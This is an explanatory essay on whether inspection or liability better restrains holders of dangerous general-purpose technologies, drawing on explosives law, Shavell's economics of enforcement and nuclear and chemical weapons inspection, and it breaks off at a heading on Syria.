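# Liability versus Inspection as Enforcement Tools for Dangerous General-Purpose Technologies

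## What inspection and liability mean

Inspection and liability are two ways for a society to restrain the people who hold a dangerous technology. Under inspection, officials check who holds it, or what the holders do with it, before any harm happens. Under liability, the holders must by law pay for the harm they cause, and the prospect of paying is supposed to make them careful. The question of which to use, or how to combine them, has come up for explosives, pollution and nuclear power, and comes up again for artificial intelligence and for molecular manufacturing, the proposed building of products atom by atom.

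The state can require a firm that stores dynamite to hold a licence, and can send an inspector to look at the store, count the stock and check the locks. Or it can rely on liability, leaving the firm alone and letting the neighbours sue if the store blows up. American firms that store explosives are subject to both, which makes them a convenient example of what each involves.

### Checking the store

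The federal inspectors work for the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF). The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Review of ATF's Explosives Inspection Program* (2013) describes a visit. The inspector reviews the firm's past violations, interviews the people in charge and confirms that everyone with access to explosives has passed a background check. The inspector then checks that the magazine, the building or container where explosives are kept, is sound and stands far enough from roads and houses for the weight it holds. Finally, the inspector counts the stock and compares the count with the firm's books. Since 2003 federal law has required ATF to inspect every licensee's magazines at least once every three years. Under ATF's *§ 555.24 Right of entry and examination*, officers may enter a licensee's premises during business hours to examine records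 and stored explosives, and ATF can revoke the licence of a firm that refuses them entry.

Nearly all of this is inspection of possession, which checks who has the material, how much they have, where they keep it and how it is locked up. Inspection of use checks what the holder does with it. For explosives, that job falls largely to agencies other than ATF. ATF's *Explosives in the United States* (2025) lists the Mine Safety and Health Administration for blasting at mines, and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration for job sites and explosives factories. Use is harder to check than possession because a magazine stays in place, whereas a blast is over in a second and a production line may run differently on the day of the visit. Comparing stock with records gives only indirect evidence of use, since it can show that dynamite is missing but not where it went.

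A disaster at a Tennessee munitions plant shows why the difference matters. On October 10, 2025, an explosion at Accurate Energetic Systems killed 16 workers in a building used for melting explosives and pouring them into tubes. State investigators later concluded that the company had put too many people and far too much explosive in that building at one time, according to CBS News' *Dozens of safety violations found at Tennessee munitions factory*. The company disputes the findings. If the investigators are right, the fault lay in how the plant ran its process, and counting the stock in its magazines would not have revealed it.

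An outright ban differs from both sorts of inspection. Yolo County, California, has banned fireworks businesses since 2001. A ban rules out legitimate uses along with dangerous ones, and somebody still has to look for violators, but an inspector only has to find the banned item to establish a violation. Under a licensing system, an inspector who finds dynamite in a quarry's magazine must also determine what it is for.

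### When almost every holder is innocent

A general-purpose technology has many ordinary uses, some of which can be turned to great harm, so an inspector can't tell from possession alone what the holder intends. A shell full of nerve gas is a special-purpose weapon with one use, and an inspector who finds one where the law forbids it needs little more evidence. Explosives are general-purpose. They are used in mining, quarrying and construction, and also, as the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General notes, in air bags and medical procedures that break up kidney stones. The United States used slightly less than 3.2 billion pounds of them in 2022.

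Criminal use is tiny by comparison. ATF's *2025 Explosives Incident Report* counts 254 bombings in the year and six thefts from licensed firms. Of the 1,076 main charges that investigators logged from explosions between 2021 and 2025, only two were dynamite, though 415 were unknown.

An inspector who walks into a licensed magazine is therefore almost certainly looking at the property of somebody harmless. ATF's *Facts and Figures for Fiscal Year 2025* provides some support for this. Of 3,304 compliance inspections of explosives businesses, 2,736 found no violations and six led to a recommendation to revoke the licence. The most common violation was a late or inaccurate daily stock summary, with 703 citations, compared with 90 for unlawful storage. These figures alone can't show whether the industry is well behaved, perhaps because inspectors come, or whether a visit every three years catches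 bad bookkeeping and misses worse things.

Inspectors can learn little about an owner's plans from the explosives themselves, so they rely on proxies for intent. Federal law bars seven classes of people from handling explosives for a licensee, including convicted felons, fugitives and people dishonourably discharged from the military. Stock counts are another proxy, since a diverted crate leaves less stock than the records show. These proxies are rough, and explosives are a mild case of the problem because they are bulky, have to be stored somewhere, and have only about 9,000 federal licence and permit holders nationwide. A technology that runs on ordinary computers or laboratory equipment would have far more lawful owners and give inspectors much less to examine.

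### Paying for the harm

Liability applies after an injury, regardless of intent. The victim sues and must show that there was harm and that the defendant caused it. Under some rules, the victim must also show that the defendant was at fault. If the victim succeeds, the court orders the defendant to pay a sum of money, called damages.

On December 7, 1973, for example, about 80,000 pounds of explosives went off in a magazine north of Anchorage and damaged buildings up to two miles away, and in some places farther. The building owners' insurers and others sued Yukon Equipment, which ran the magazine, and Du Pont, which leased it. The Supreme Court of Alaska decided the case in *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund Ins. Co.* (1978).

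Nobody doubted the harm, but the companies contested the cause, with some reason. Four young men had broken in, set a charge and fled, apparently to cover up their theft of explosives from the site a day or two before. The companies argued that this crime relieved them of responsibility. The judges disagreed because the companies knew intruders had broken into their magazines at least six times already, and because destroying a building to hide a theft is not so extraordinary. An explosion was also exactly the kind of harm that makes storing explosives dangerous.

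Under negligence, a defendant pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability it pays for the harm it caused, however careful it was. Shavell (2008), in *Liability for accidents*, calls negligence the dominant rule and says that courts keep strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities, such as the use of explosives. In the Alaska case, the magazine stood on land that the federal government had set aside for storing explosives, more than 3,800 feet from the nearest building with any other purpose, and it apparently met the federal siting rules. In a negligence trial, the companies could have cited these facts as evidence of reasonable care, although the six break-ins would have counted against them. The Supreme Court of Alaska applied strict liability, under which none of this was a defence, so the owner of a store that satisfies its inspectors can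 still owe the neighbours for their houses. In the court's view, the damage was a cost of the explosives business, and the business should bear it.

Negligence is also narrower than the everyday sense of "reasonable care" suggests. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Weil gives the example of a driver who runs someone over in an SUV. The court will ask whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the driver needed such a large vehicle or whether the trip was worth the risk to other people. In a negligence case, a court would likewise judge a dynamite firm on its locks and guards, but probably not on its decision to keep so much dynamite. Strict liability covers that decision too, because the firm pays for any harm the extra dynamite causes, even if it was careful.

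There are two main kinds of damages. Compensatory damages equal the victim's loss, such as the price of rebuilding a house, medical bills, or the lost income of a dead parent. Punitive damages are added to punish the defendant or deter others. Damages differ from fines, which regulators impose for breaking rules. After the Tennessee explosion, the state's worker-safety agency imposed the largest penalty in its history, $3,133,900 for 100 violations. Tennessee OSHA (2026) explained that its formula doesn't take account of the number of deaths and that the agency doesn't determine what caused an accident or who was at fault. The families of two of the dead each demanded $150 million from the company. A settlement demand is an opening bid and doesn't show what a court would award, but these demands concern the harm the explosion did to people, while the fine concerns the rules the company broke.

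Most firms buy liability insurance, under which an insurer pays the damages in return for a regular premium. Shavell explains that insurance only partly removes a firm's reason to be careful. If the insurer can observe how careful the firm is, it can charge careless firms more. If it cannot, the typical policy covers only part of the loss, so the firm still bears some of it, though the firm will tend to take less care than it should. An insurer that wants to observe care has to send someone to look, so a liability system can end up with inspectors who work for the insurer.

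### Which activities carry strict liability

American lawyers call the activities that carry strict liability "abnormally dangerous". The usual definition comes from the American Law Institute, a private body whose Restatements set out the rules that courts have developed. The current text, reprinted in Lewis & Clark Law School's *Strict Liability*, sets two conditions. The activity must create "a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm" even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must not be "one of common usage". Blasting with dynamite meets both conditions, and according to Weil, so does keeping a pet tiger. The Institute's earlier commentary, which the Alaska judges quoted, held that explosives meet the second condition because comparatively few people handle them, even though the construction industry depends on their work.

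The second condition, that the activity be uncommon, is hard for a general-purpose technology to meet, because the activity becomes more common as more people find uses for the technology, however dangerous it is. Shavell (2024) regards the condition as a serious policy mistake because it excludes every common dangerous activity from strict liability, and would keep only the test of dangerousness. An earlier version of the argument, Shavell (2018), surveyed other countries and found that only the United States limits strict liability this way. Under this rule, a technology could start out under strict liability while a few specialists have it, then move to negligence as it spreads, when the total harm is likely to grow.

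It is uncertain how far that would happen in practice, since American courts do not all apply the same test. A 1977 version of the Restatement made common usage one of six factors for a judge to weigh. The Alaska majority declined to weigh factors for explosives, reasoning that a century of decisions had settled the point. One justice agreed with the result but wanted to apply the six factors. Courts in Colorado and New Mexico had held owners strictly liable for stored explosives only where the site was unsuitable.

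### The standard complaints

People object to inspection because it invites concealment, the hiding of a capability, an activity or evidence from inspectors or courts. The people with most to fear from a visit have the most reason to avoid one. Prosecutors in Yolo County allege this kind of concealment at a fireworks warehouse near the town of Esparto, which exploded on July 1, 2025 and killed seven people. CapRadio's *Eight indicted in deadly Esparto blast* (2026) reports that, according to the indictment, about a million pounds of explosives were on the property that day, in a county where the whole trade was illegal. Some of those involved held genuine state or federal licences, but ATF had licensed none of the more than 50 storage containers. The alleged leader could not lawfully hold a federal explosives licence, and the company's licence was in other people's names. The landowner, a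 lieutenant in the sheriff's office, allegedly signed a form that described a new warehouse as a farm building. No court has yet tested these charges. If they hold up, a licensing system and a ban together led to a decade of false paperwork without improving safety.

The other objection to inspection is that it is expensive and that inspectors cut corners to save money. ATF's 722 investigators are responsible for nearly 128,000 firearms licensees as well as for the explosives trade. In 2013 the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General found them inspecting some users of explosive pest-control devices by telephone, and often taking the users' word that they had nothing stronger. Fewer than half of the explosives firms that closed between 2006 and 2011 had handed over their records. Worker-safety inspectors are stretched too. *Tennessee became the face of the nation's deadliest 21st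 century explosion* (Eggers, 2026) reports that the Tennessee agency last visited the munitions plant in 2019, cited it for violations and never went back to check. Inspectors who cannot visit every site have to guess which ones are dangerous, and federal regulators guessed badly here. They class explosives manufacturing as a "low hazard" industry, so such plants have not been a priority.

Critics of liability say that it comes too late. The Tennessee workers were dead before any court was involved, and a year later their families were still fighting for a hearing. The company argued that their only remedy was workers' compensation, a state scheme that pays for workplace injuries without a lawsuit. In October 2026 a judge let the case go forward. Defenders of liability fairly reply that the threat of a lawsuit influences owners beforehand, when they are deciding whether to pay for a better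 lock. This reply assumes that owners expect victims to find out who hurt them, sue and collect.

Victims often cannot collect because many firms are judgment-proof, meaning they are unable to pay the full damages they could owe. Weil points out that in the most extreme case, nobody could sue over human extinction. Lawsuits are also expensive. Shavell cites estimates that lawyers, courts and the parties' own time use up a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim. But society bears these costs only when somebody has been hurt, whereas it pays for inspectors every year.

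In July 2026 the families of six of the people killed at Esparto brought their own suit, seeking compensation from more than two dozen defendants and punitive damages from several. The defendants include the fireworks companies and the landowners, as well as the state fire marshal, the county and the sheriff. According to the summary of the complaint in *'Tread lightly'* (Laschinsky and Micek, 2026), the families accuse officials of knowing about the operation for nearly four years and choosing not to shut it down.

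## The economics of choosing between inspection and liability

Economists who compare inspection with liability assume that a firm will spend money on safety if carelessness would cost it more. Both tools raise the cost of carelessness, but they differ in what triggers that cost. In *Prior Regulation versus Post Liability* (1977), the economist Donald Wittman described the choice as one between monitoring inputs and monitoring outputs. Inputs are actions that make harm more or less likely, such as driving fast, and the output is the harm. A speeding ticket penalises an input, so the driver owes it even if nobody was hurt, whereas damages after a crash penalise the output.

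Visscher (2006), in *Monitoring and Supervision in the Economic Analysis of Safety and Security*, links Wittman's distinction to the work of the economist Steven Shavell, who separates penalties for dangerous acts from penalties for harm and adds a third method, preventing the act. Shavell (1993), in *The Optimal Structure of Law Enforcement*, sorted legal methods by when they apply, what sanction they use and who starts the case. Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law*, follows the same outline and uses a reservoir as an example. Society can fence it off, punish anyone who pollutes it, or make polluters pay after the pollution hurts people. An inspector can help prevent dangerous acts, by refusing to let an unsafe restaurant open, or help punish them, by reporting a hotel that runs without sprinklers. Liability applies only after harm has occurred, such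 as a hotel fire.

### What the choice depends on

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four factors that determine whether liability or regulation is better: whether the authorities or the firm knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue it, and what each system costs to run. Shavell uses "regulation" to mean safety rules that officials enforce, and officials usually check compliance through inspection.

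A firm usually knows its own operation better than an official does, and this favours liability. If officials don't know how likely anyone is to step on an exposed live wire, they can't set a sensible fine for leaving it there, but a court can make the owner pay if somebody does. Sometimes officials know more. If the state knows that an insecticide causes cancer but the people spraying it don't, the threat of a lawsuit won't change what they do. The state could tell them, although Shavell notes that this can be costly or impossible.

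Liability also works only if the defendant can pay and the victim knows whom to sue. A cancer that follows a nuclear leak may have many other causes, and food poisoning can be hard to trace to a particular kitchen. An inspector who finds a filthy kitchen can fine the owner without tracing anybody's illness.

Liability generally costs less to run than inspection, because courts look only at the small share of careless acts that hurt somebody. Shavell guesses that a system for punishing all such carelessness would have at least a thousand times as many cases to consider. Officials keep inspection affordable by choosing things that are easy to check, such as whether a hotel has sprinklers, and mostly ignoring things like how much wood the owner keeps in the basement. *Product Safety Regulation and the Law of Torts* (1994) concludes that lawsuits are the better tool for very unlikely accidents,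 since writing and enforcing a rule for every remote possibility would be slow and expensive. That is sensible for accidents a firm can pay for, but rarity makes liability weaker when the accidents are very large.

Shavell thought that existing law broadly follows these considerations, with liability covering everyday accidents and regulation covering serious hazards to health and the environment, but later called much of the reasoning behind this view "frankly conjectural". The pattern also gives no clear answer for a dangerous general-purpose technology. Two considerations favour liability: holders know far more than officials about what they are doing with the technology, and nearly all of them are harmless, which makes inspection expensive for what it finds. But the worst harm could exceed anything they own, which favours inspection, though how strongly depends on the figures involved.

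### A firm that cannot pay

Suppose an accident at a plant would cause $10 billion of harm. The chance of an accident in any year is 2%, or 1% if the firm spends $50 million a year on care. That spending lowers the expected harm from $200 million to $100 million a year, so its benefit is twice its cost.

How strongly liability encourages a firm to take care depends on how much the firm has to lose. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) explains that a firm that owes more than it owns will treat the award as equal to its assets, because it can't lose more. If a firm under strict liability has $3 billion in assets and takes no precautions, it might have a 2% chance each year of losing everything, an average cost of $60 million a year. If precautions cost $50 million a year and reduce that chance to 1%, the average total rises to $80 million, so the firm does not take them. They would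 be worthwhile for the firm only if it had at least $5 billion in assets, because only then would reducing the risk by one percentage point save it $50 million a year.

Under negligence the same firm takes care. Skipping it still costs $60 million on average, but a firm that has spent the $50 million has done what the law requires and owes nothing if the accident happens anyway. Care therefore removes the whole 2% chance of paying, where under strict liability it removes only half of it. Assets of $2.5 billion are enough, since 2% of $2.5 billion is $50 million. The general rule is:

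*assets needed = cost of care ÷ reduction in the firm's chance of having to pay*

The advantage of a negligence rule depends on how courts treat causation. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, note that a careless firm may escape liability by showing that the accident would have happened even with proper care. That is true of half the accidents at this plant. If courts could tell which half, skipping care would add only one percentage point to the firm's chance of paying, and the firm would again need $5 billion for care to be worth its cost.

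Negligence also lets a careful firm pay nothing for the 1% risk that remains, so the neighbours bear $100 million of expected harm a year, and the firm may run a plant that earns much less than that. Strict liability would charge the firm for the remaining risk, but only a firm with the full $10 billion would bear all of it. Shavell gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of doing billions in damage, because $100 million is the most it can lose.

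A fine for skipping care can deter firms with far smaller assets than either liability rule can. If an inspector is certain to notice, any fine above $50 million deters a firm that can pay it. If the inspector notices only one time in ten, a fine of a little over $500 million is enough. In the 2003 chapter, Shavell gives a similar example of a person who would gain 50 from an act with a 10% chance of causing harm of 1,000. Damages deter this person only if he has at least 500 to lose, while a certain penalty of 100 deters him as long as he has at least 50.

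The gap widens as accidents become rarer and larger. Suppose the plant could do $100 billion of harm, and care cut the chance from 0.2% to 0.1%. Care would be worth the same as before, but under strict liability only a firm with at least $50 billion in assets would take it. The fine needed to induce care would stay the same. So the argument that lawsuits suit unlikely events fails for the most harmful ones.

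Insurance could cover the damages a firm can't pay, but such a firm has little reason to buy it. Shavell describes someone with $30,000 who could owe $100,000. For that person, 70 percent of the premium for full coverage would pay for losses that victims would otherwise bear. For a firm with $1 billion whose plant could cause $10 billion in harm, the share would be 90 percent.

Governments can also bar firms from an activity unless they have enough assets. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that such a rule can help, but the best minimum is always lower than the full harm. A firm with assets just short of the full harm already has nearly the right incentives, and requiring assets equal to the full harm would shut out some firms whose work is worth more than the risk it creates.

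### An injurer nobody sues

Some firms have plenty of money but never face a claim. Their victims may not know who hurt them, or may each have lost too little to justify hiring a lawyer.

Damages should equal the harm divided by the chance that the injurer has to pay them. Suppose a leak from a factory does $10 million of harm, and victims sue after only half of such leaks. If courts award $10 million, the factory pays an average of $5 million per leak and will take too little care. If they award $20 million, it pays an average of $10 million, which equals the harm. A. Mitchell Polinsky and Shavell set out this rule in *Punitive Damages: An Economic Analysis* (1998), and Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan describe punitive damages as the typical solution for injurers who escape court.

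This reason for punitive damages is unusual because it doesn't depend on how badly the defendant behaved. A firm whose solvent leak into a river could easily have gone undetected might owe several times the harm, even if it was only slightly careless. A firm whose explosives magazine blows up and breaks windows two miles away would owe no more than the harm, because the explosion is easy to trace to the firm.

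The multiplier has practical limits. Visscher notes that many countries do not accept punitive damages, and that large awards may exceed what the injurer owns. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan explain why raising the award does not solve the second problem. A larger award can make up for victims who fail to sue, because their failure reduces the firm's expected payment proportionally, but it cannot make a firm pay more than it has.

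Both problems can occur together. If the victims of the $10 billion plant sued only half the time, a court applying the multiplier would award $20 billion, but a firm with $3 billion would still lose only $3 billion. A firm would need twice the assets for care to be worthwhile, $10 billion under strict liability and $5 billion under negligence, and no multiplier would reduce that requirement. This limit on what a firm can pay is one reason for the proposal to charge AI companies extra damages for near misses, incidents that did limited harm but could have been catastrophic, while the company can still pay.

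### What inspection costs

How well a fine deters likewise depends on the chance of getting caught. If a firm gains $1 million a year by breaking a safety rule and the fine is $10 million, breaking the rule stops being worthwhile once the annual chance of a fine reaches 10%.

Inspectors miss some violations, so they must visit more than 10% of sites each year to catch 10% of violations. If a visit uncovers 90% of the violations at a site, inspectors must visit about 11% of sites a year. If firms hide their violations well enough that a visit uncovers only 30%, inspectors must visit about 33%. With 10,000 sites and a cost of $20,000 a visit, the annual bill is about $22 million without concealment and $67 million with it.

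Most of this inspection money is spent on visits to firms that would have obeyed the rule anyway. If one site in a hundred would otherwise break the rule, each violation prevented costs about $222,000, or $667,000 if violators conceal what they are doing. If only one in a thousand would, these costs are ten times as high. A general-purpose technology with many law-abiding owners is therefore expensive to police through inspection, even when each visit is cheap.

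When inspectors visit 11% of sites, a firm that hides its violation well cuts its average fine from $1 million to about $333,000. It would therefore gain by spending up to $667,000 a year on concealment, such as false books or a second warehouse.

The cheapest response is a larger fine. At $30 million, inspecting 11% of sites is again enough to deter violations, even if each visit uncovers only 30% of them. But a firm with only $10 million is deterred no more by a $30 million fine than by a $10 million one, so the judgment-proof problem limits inspection too, though at a much lower level of assets than it limits liability. The larger fine also triples what a violator can save by hiding. If a visit uncovers fewer than 10% of violations and the fine stays at $10 million, even inspecting every site every year would leave the violation profitable.

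Kaplow and Shavell, in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, propose saving on enforcement by letting violators report themselves in return for a smaller penalty. Here the penalty would be slightly under the $1 million that a silent violator can expect to pay on average. Reporting is then a little cheaper than staying silent, breaking the rule is hardly more attractive than before, and inspectors need not investigate the firms that have confessed. However, the scheme works only if silent firms still risk being caught, so a firm that is confident it has hidden its violation won't report.

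All these calculations assume that firms know the odds and act on them. Only field evidence, such as studies of pollution and workplace safety, can test that assumption.

### Using both tools

According to *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen, 1987), economists had generally treated liability and regulation as substitutes and recommended whichever was cheaper to administer. The threat of a lawsuit is cheaper than a permit system when someone fells a tree in their garden, while rules are cheaper than millions of lawsuits over air pollution. Legislators and courts, however, often use both. An American drug company must test a new drug before selling it, and is strictly liable if the drug then hurts people.

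Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, offers a reason for using liability and regulation together. In the model, firms differ in how much harm they could do, and each firm knows its own risk but regulators do not. Regulators therefore have to set a single standard of care, suited to the average firm. Under liability, each firm can match its care to its own risk, but it takes too little care because it might escape a lawsuit or be unable to pay damages.

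An example along the lines of Shavell's model shows how liability and inspection work together. Half the sites could do $4 million of harm and the other half $196 million. A site that spends $*x* million on care has a 1/(1 + *x*) chance of an accident, so an accident is certain if it spends nothing, and the chance falls to a half if it spends $1 million and a tenth if it spends $9 million. Every firm can pay for the harm it causes, but victims sue only a quarter of the time. Officials can enforce a standard at no cost.

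| Policy | Small site spends | Large site spends | Average cost of care plus expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | $1 million | $13 million | $15 million |
| Liability alone | nothing | $6 million | $19 million |
| One standard for all | $9 million | $9 million | $19 million |
| Liability with a lower standard | $1 million | $6 million | $18.5 million |

In this example, liability alone and the standard alone produce equally good results. Under liability, every site takes too little care. Under the standard, the small sites waste money and the large ones still spend too little. Adding liability to the $9 million standard would change nothing, because the threat of a lawsuit would not make any site spend more than that. With liability in place, lowering the standard to $1 million improves the result, because the small sites stop wasting money and the large ones still spend $6 million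 for fear of being sued.

The gain is modest because victims rarely sue. If they sued half the time, liability alone would bring the average cost down to about $16 million, and a standard would add very little. If they almost never sued, the best policy would be the $9 million standard alone. Shavell proves the same pattern for the general model. Using both is best when liability works imperfectly but still makes some firms do more than the standard requires, and the standard should then be lower than it would be on its own. When firms could pay only a tiny part of the harm, as with a small firm whose technology could do $10 billion of damage, regulators must rely on the standard alone and have no reason to lower it.

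Kolstad and colleagues also recommend using both, for a different reason. In their model, every injurer can pay and every victim sues, but a firm can't be sure in advance what a court will regard as reasonable care. If the firm with the $10 billion plant had enough money to pay in full, skipping care would expose it to $200 million of expected damages, but only if a court would hold that it should have spent the $50 million. If the firm puts the chance of that below 25%, it won't spend the money. When the legal standard is nearly certain, a firm can instead take too much care, because a little extra ensures that it won't be held liable for any of the damages.

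Kolstad and colleagues give genetic engineering, then new, as an example of great uncertainty about the legal standard, and car accidents as an example of very little. Negligence on its own is therefore least reliable for new technologies. They show that a safety standard set in advance can correct this problem. They also conclude that the standard should be lower than the ideal level of care, a result they call "startling", because the threat of a lawsuit will lead firms to take the remaining care. This works only if officials know enough to choose a sensible minimum, and when a technology is new they may know no more than the courts do.

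### People whom no penalty deters

Some people will not respond to either a fine or damages, perhaps because they have no money or feel sure that nobody will catch them. Shavell observes in the 2003 chapter that people who commit crimes such as robbery and murder often have few or no assets, so money penalties alone would be grossly inadequate, and the law threatens them with prison. A few people want to cause the harm and do not expect to survive it, so prison does not deter them either.

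Only prevention remains, and it doesn't depend on what the person fears. Shavell's examples include a fence around a reservoir, a tollgate that keeps trucks with hazardous cargo out of a tunnel, and a police officer who takes away a gun. Imprisonment also counts when its purpose is to keep a dangerous person away from others.

Inspection can prevent harm too, if the inspector arrives in time, but it costs far more when violators don't care about fines. In the example with 10,000 sites, visiting 11% of them was enough because a 10% chance of a fine deterred the other violators. If the fine deterred no one, the same visits would catch 10% of violators and the other 90% would go ahead. To catch 90%, inspectors would have to visit every site, at a cost of $200 million a year. If concealment meant that each visit uncovered only 30% of violations, they would need about seven visits to every site,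 costing $1.4 billion. Even that assumes each visit is equally likely to find what earlier ones missed, when a violation hidden well enough to escape one visit would probably escape later ones too.

Barriers are often cheaper than searches; fencing a reservoir, for example, may cost much less than posting guards around it. But some activities are hard to block with a barrier. Shavell remarks that society could prevent bad driving by seating a police officer beside every driver, which would be prohibitively expensive. Barriers also stop innocent people when officials can't tell who is dangerous. A state that doesn't know which gun owners will threaten somebody has to choose between disarming all of them and waiting until one of them draws a gun. Blocking everyone's access to a general-purpose technology would mean giving up most of its ordinary uses.

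Another approach is to impose liability on somebody who does respond to penalties. The thieves who blew up the Alaskan magazine presumably could not have paid for the damage, and the prospect of a lawsuit did not stop them. The companies the court held liable had far more to lose and could have guarded the site better. Visscher describes similar reasoning behind the rule that employers must pay for harm their employees cause, since an employer usually has more money and can influence how the employees behave. This approach works only if the dangerous person needs something that a solvent owner controls.

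## Weapons inspections: nuclear, chemical and biological

Governments rely on inspection, and rarely on liability, to stop one another from building nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. No international court can hear a claim against a state that hasn't accepted its authority, and a state that started a nuclear war might be unable to pay compensation. Iraq did pay about $52 billion to victims of its 1990 invasion of Kuwait, but only after it had lost the war and the UN Security Council had taken a share of its oil revenue.

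The inspectors' task varies greatly with the weapon. Nuclear weapons need materials that are scarce and hard to make. Chemical weapons can be made from industrial chemicals, and biological weapons can be made with microbes and equipment that hospitals and vaccine makers use every day.

### Counting uranium and plutonium

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, allows its members to run reactors but forbids all except five of them to have nuclear weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that they comply through safeguards, which rely on the fact that a bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and a country can produce these only with large, specialised plants. If inspectors can keep track of the material, they don't have to guess what a country intends.

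Like American explosives inspectors, they compare the stock with the operator's books, in this case by weighing and sampling the material:

*missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock*

Between visits, cameras and tamper-evident seals show whether anyone has opened a store of nuclear material. The IAEA measures losses against a "significant quantity" of 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium or 8 kilograms of plutonium, roughly what a country would need for a first bomb. It aims to detect the loss of one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within a month, as it reminded Iran in a July 2025 letter (IAEA, 2025).

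Bookkeeping is less reliable at very large plants. A plant that processes 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1% could lose 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities, without the books clearly showing it. Most reactors are easier to check because inspectors can count whole fuel assemblies.

In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 facilities and other locations. It spends roughly €150 million a year from its regular budget on safeguards, or a little over €100,000 per location.

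### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Counting declared material does not detect undeclared material. Iraq had accepted safeguards, and in the 1980s IAEA inspectors visited its nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, about twice a year. They checked the enriched uranium fuel that France and the Soviet Union had supplied for its reactors and accounted for all of it. In other buildings at the centre, which the inspectors did not enter, Iraqi scientists were learning to enrich uranium for a bomb. Iraq was also building much larger enrichment plants elsewhere.

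Its main method separated uranium isotopes with huge electromagnets called calutrons. The United States had enriched uranium this way during the Second World War but then largely abandoned the method as inefficient, so few outsiders were looking for it.

The programme came to light only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War and had to accept inspectors anywhere in the country. Iraq still tried to hide it. In June 1991 inspectors photographed trucks hauling calutron parts away from a military site while Iraqi guards fired warning shots. The inspectors later learned that, after invading Kuwait, Iraq had also started a crash programme to make one bomb from the declared reactor fuel, which relied on the long gap between inspections.

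In 1997 the IAEA adopted the Additional Protocol, an extra agreement that states can choose to join. A state that joins must declare its whole nuclear industry, from uranium mines to workshops that make centrifuge parts, along with every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit on a day's notice, or two hours' notice for buildings at a site they are already inspecting. They can also wipe surfaces to collect dust, and a few specks of enriched uranium may reveal work that ended years before. The IAEA (2025) describes using the protocol and the older safeguards agreement to demand answers about possible undeclared material in Iran.

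The protocol affects how much the IAEA can conclude about a country. In 2024, 137 states had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and the protocol, according to IAEA results reprinted in Energy Jobline's *IAEA Applied Safeguards for 190 States* (2025). The agency concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75 of them. In another 61, it could conclude this only for declared material, because it was still assessing whether there was any other. A table from the Japan Atomic Energy Agency covers the 45 states with a comprehensive agreement but no protocol. The IAEA concluded that declared material was in peaceful use in 31 of them and drew no conclusion about the other 14. Only the conclusion about all material is meant to rule out a programme like Iraq's, and fewer than half of the 190 states under safeguards received it.

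Inspectors can also lose access to material they already know about. Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. That November, the IAEA (2025) reported that inspectors had returned to many undamaged facilities, but the agency was still pressing Iran for access to the damaged ones and to its enriched uranium. By then five months had passed since the attacks, compared with a detection goal of one month. Another war began in February 2026.

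### Inspecting the chemical industry

Chemical weapons are harder to control because many of their ingredients have lawful uses. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lists the chemicals of most concern and requires members to declare plants that handle them above set amounts. It also covers many ordinary chemical plants that a government could convert to weapons production. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit some of these plants each year to check that the declarations are accurate.

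The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session* (2025) lists 200 industry inspections for the year, with only six missions to take and analyse samples. Roughly 5,000 industrial sites worldwide are open to inspection, so inspectors reach about one in 25 each year. They visit the most sensitive plants more often, so the rest go longer between inspections.

The organisation has about 500 staff. According to OPCW (2025), its members approved a 2026 budget of €82.9 million, including €33.2 million for verification, and planned 210 industry inspections for 2026 and 241 for 2027. The 2026 verification budget comes to about €158,000 per industry inspection. This overstates the cost of an inspection, because the budget also covers other work, such as checking the destruction of old weapons. Even a quarter of that figure would exceed the $20,000 per visit assumed in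 the earlier example of 10,000 sites.

Deutsch (2026) reports in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* that in late November the OPCW was missing a quarter of its annual budget, largely because the United States had not paid its full share. The OPCW's head told staff that operations would pause in December.

Routine inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention cover only declared sites, so the treaty also lets any member demand a "challenge inspection" of another member's territory. The accused state must give inspectors access within the requested site, though it may protect sensitive information. The OPCW's Executive Council, a committee of member states, can block the inspection only by a three-quarters majority, according to NTI's *Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons*.

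By 2021, twenty-four years after the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect, no member had used its right to request a challenge inspection. In the treaty's early years the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violations but never requested one. In April 2018, after a chemical attack in the Syrian town of Douma, the United States and its allies launched air strikes. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have demanded an inspection instead. When allegations arose in 2025 that Sudan had used chemical weapons, Benin, Chad and Mauritania took the milder step of asking Sudan for clarification. The OPCW has no authority to open such a case itself.

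Governments probably hesitate to request challenge inspections because a request can backfire. The accuser may have to reveal how it learned of the site, and if the evidence is gone when inspectors arrive, the accused state can present the result as proof of innocence.

### Syria's false declaration

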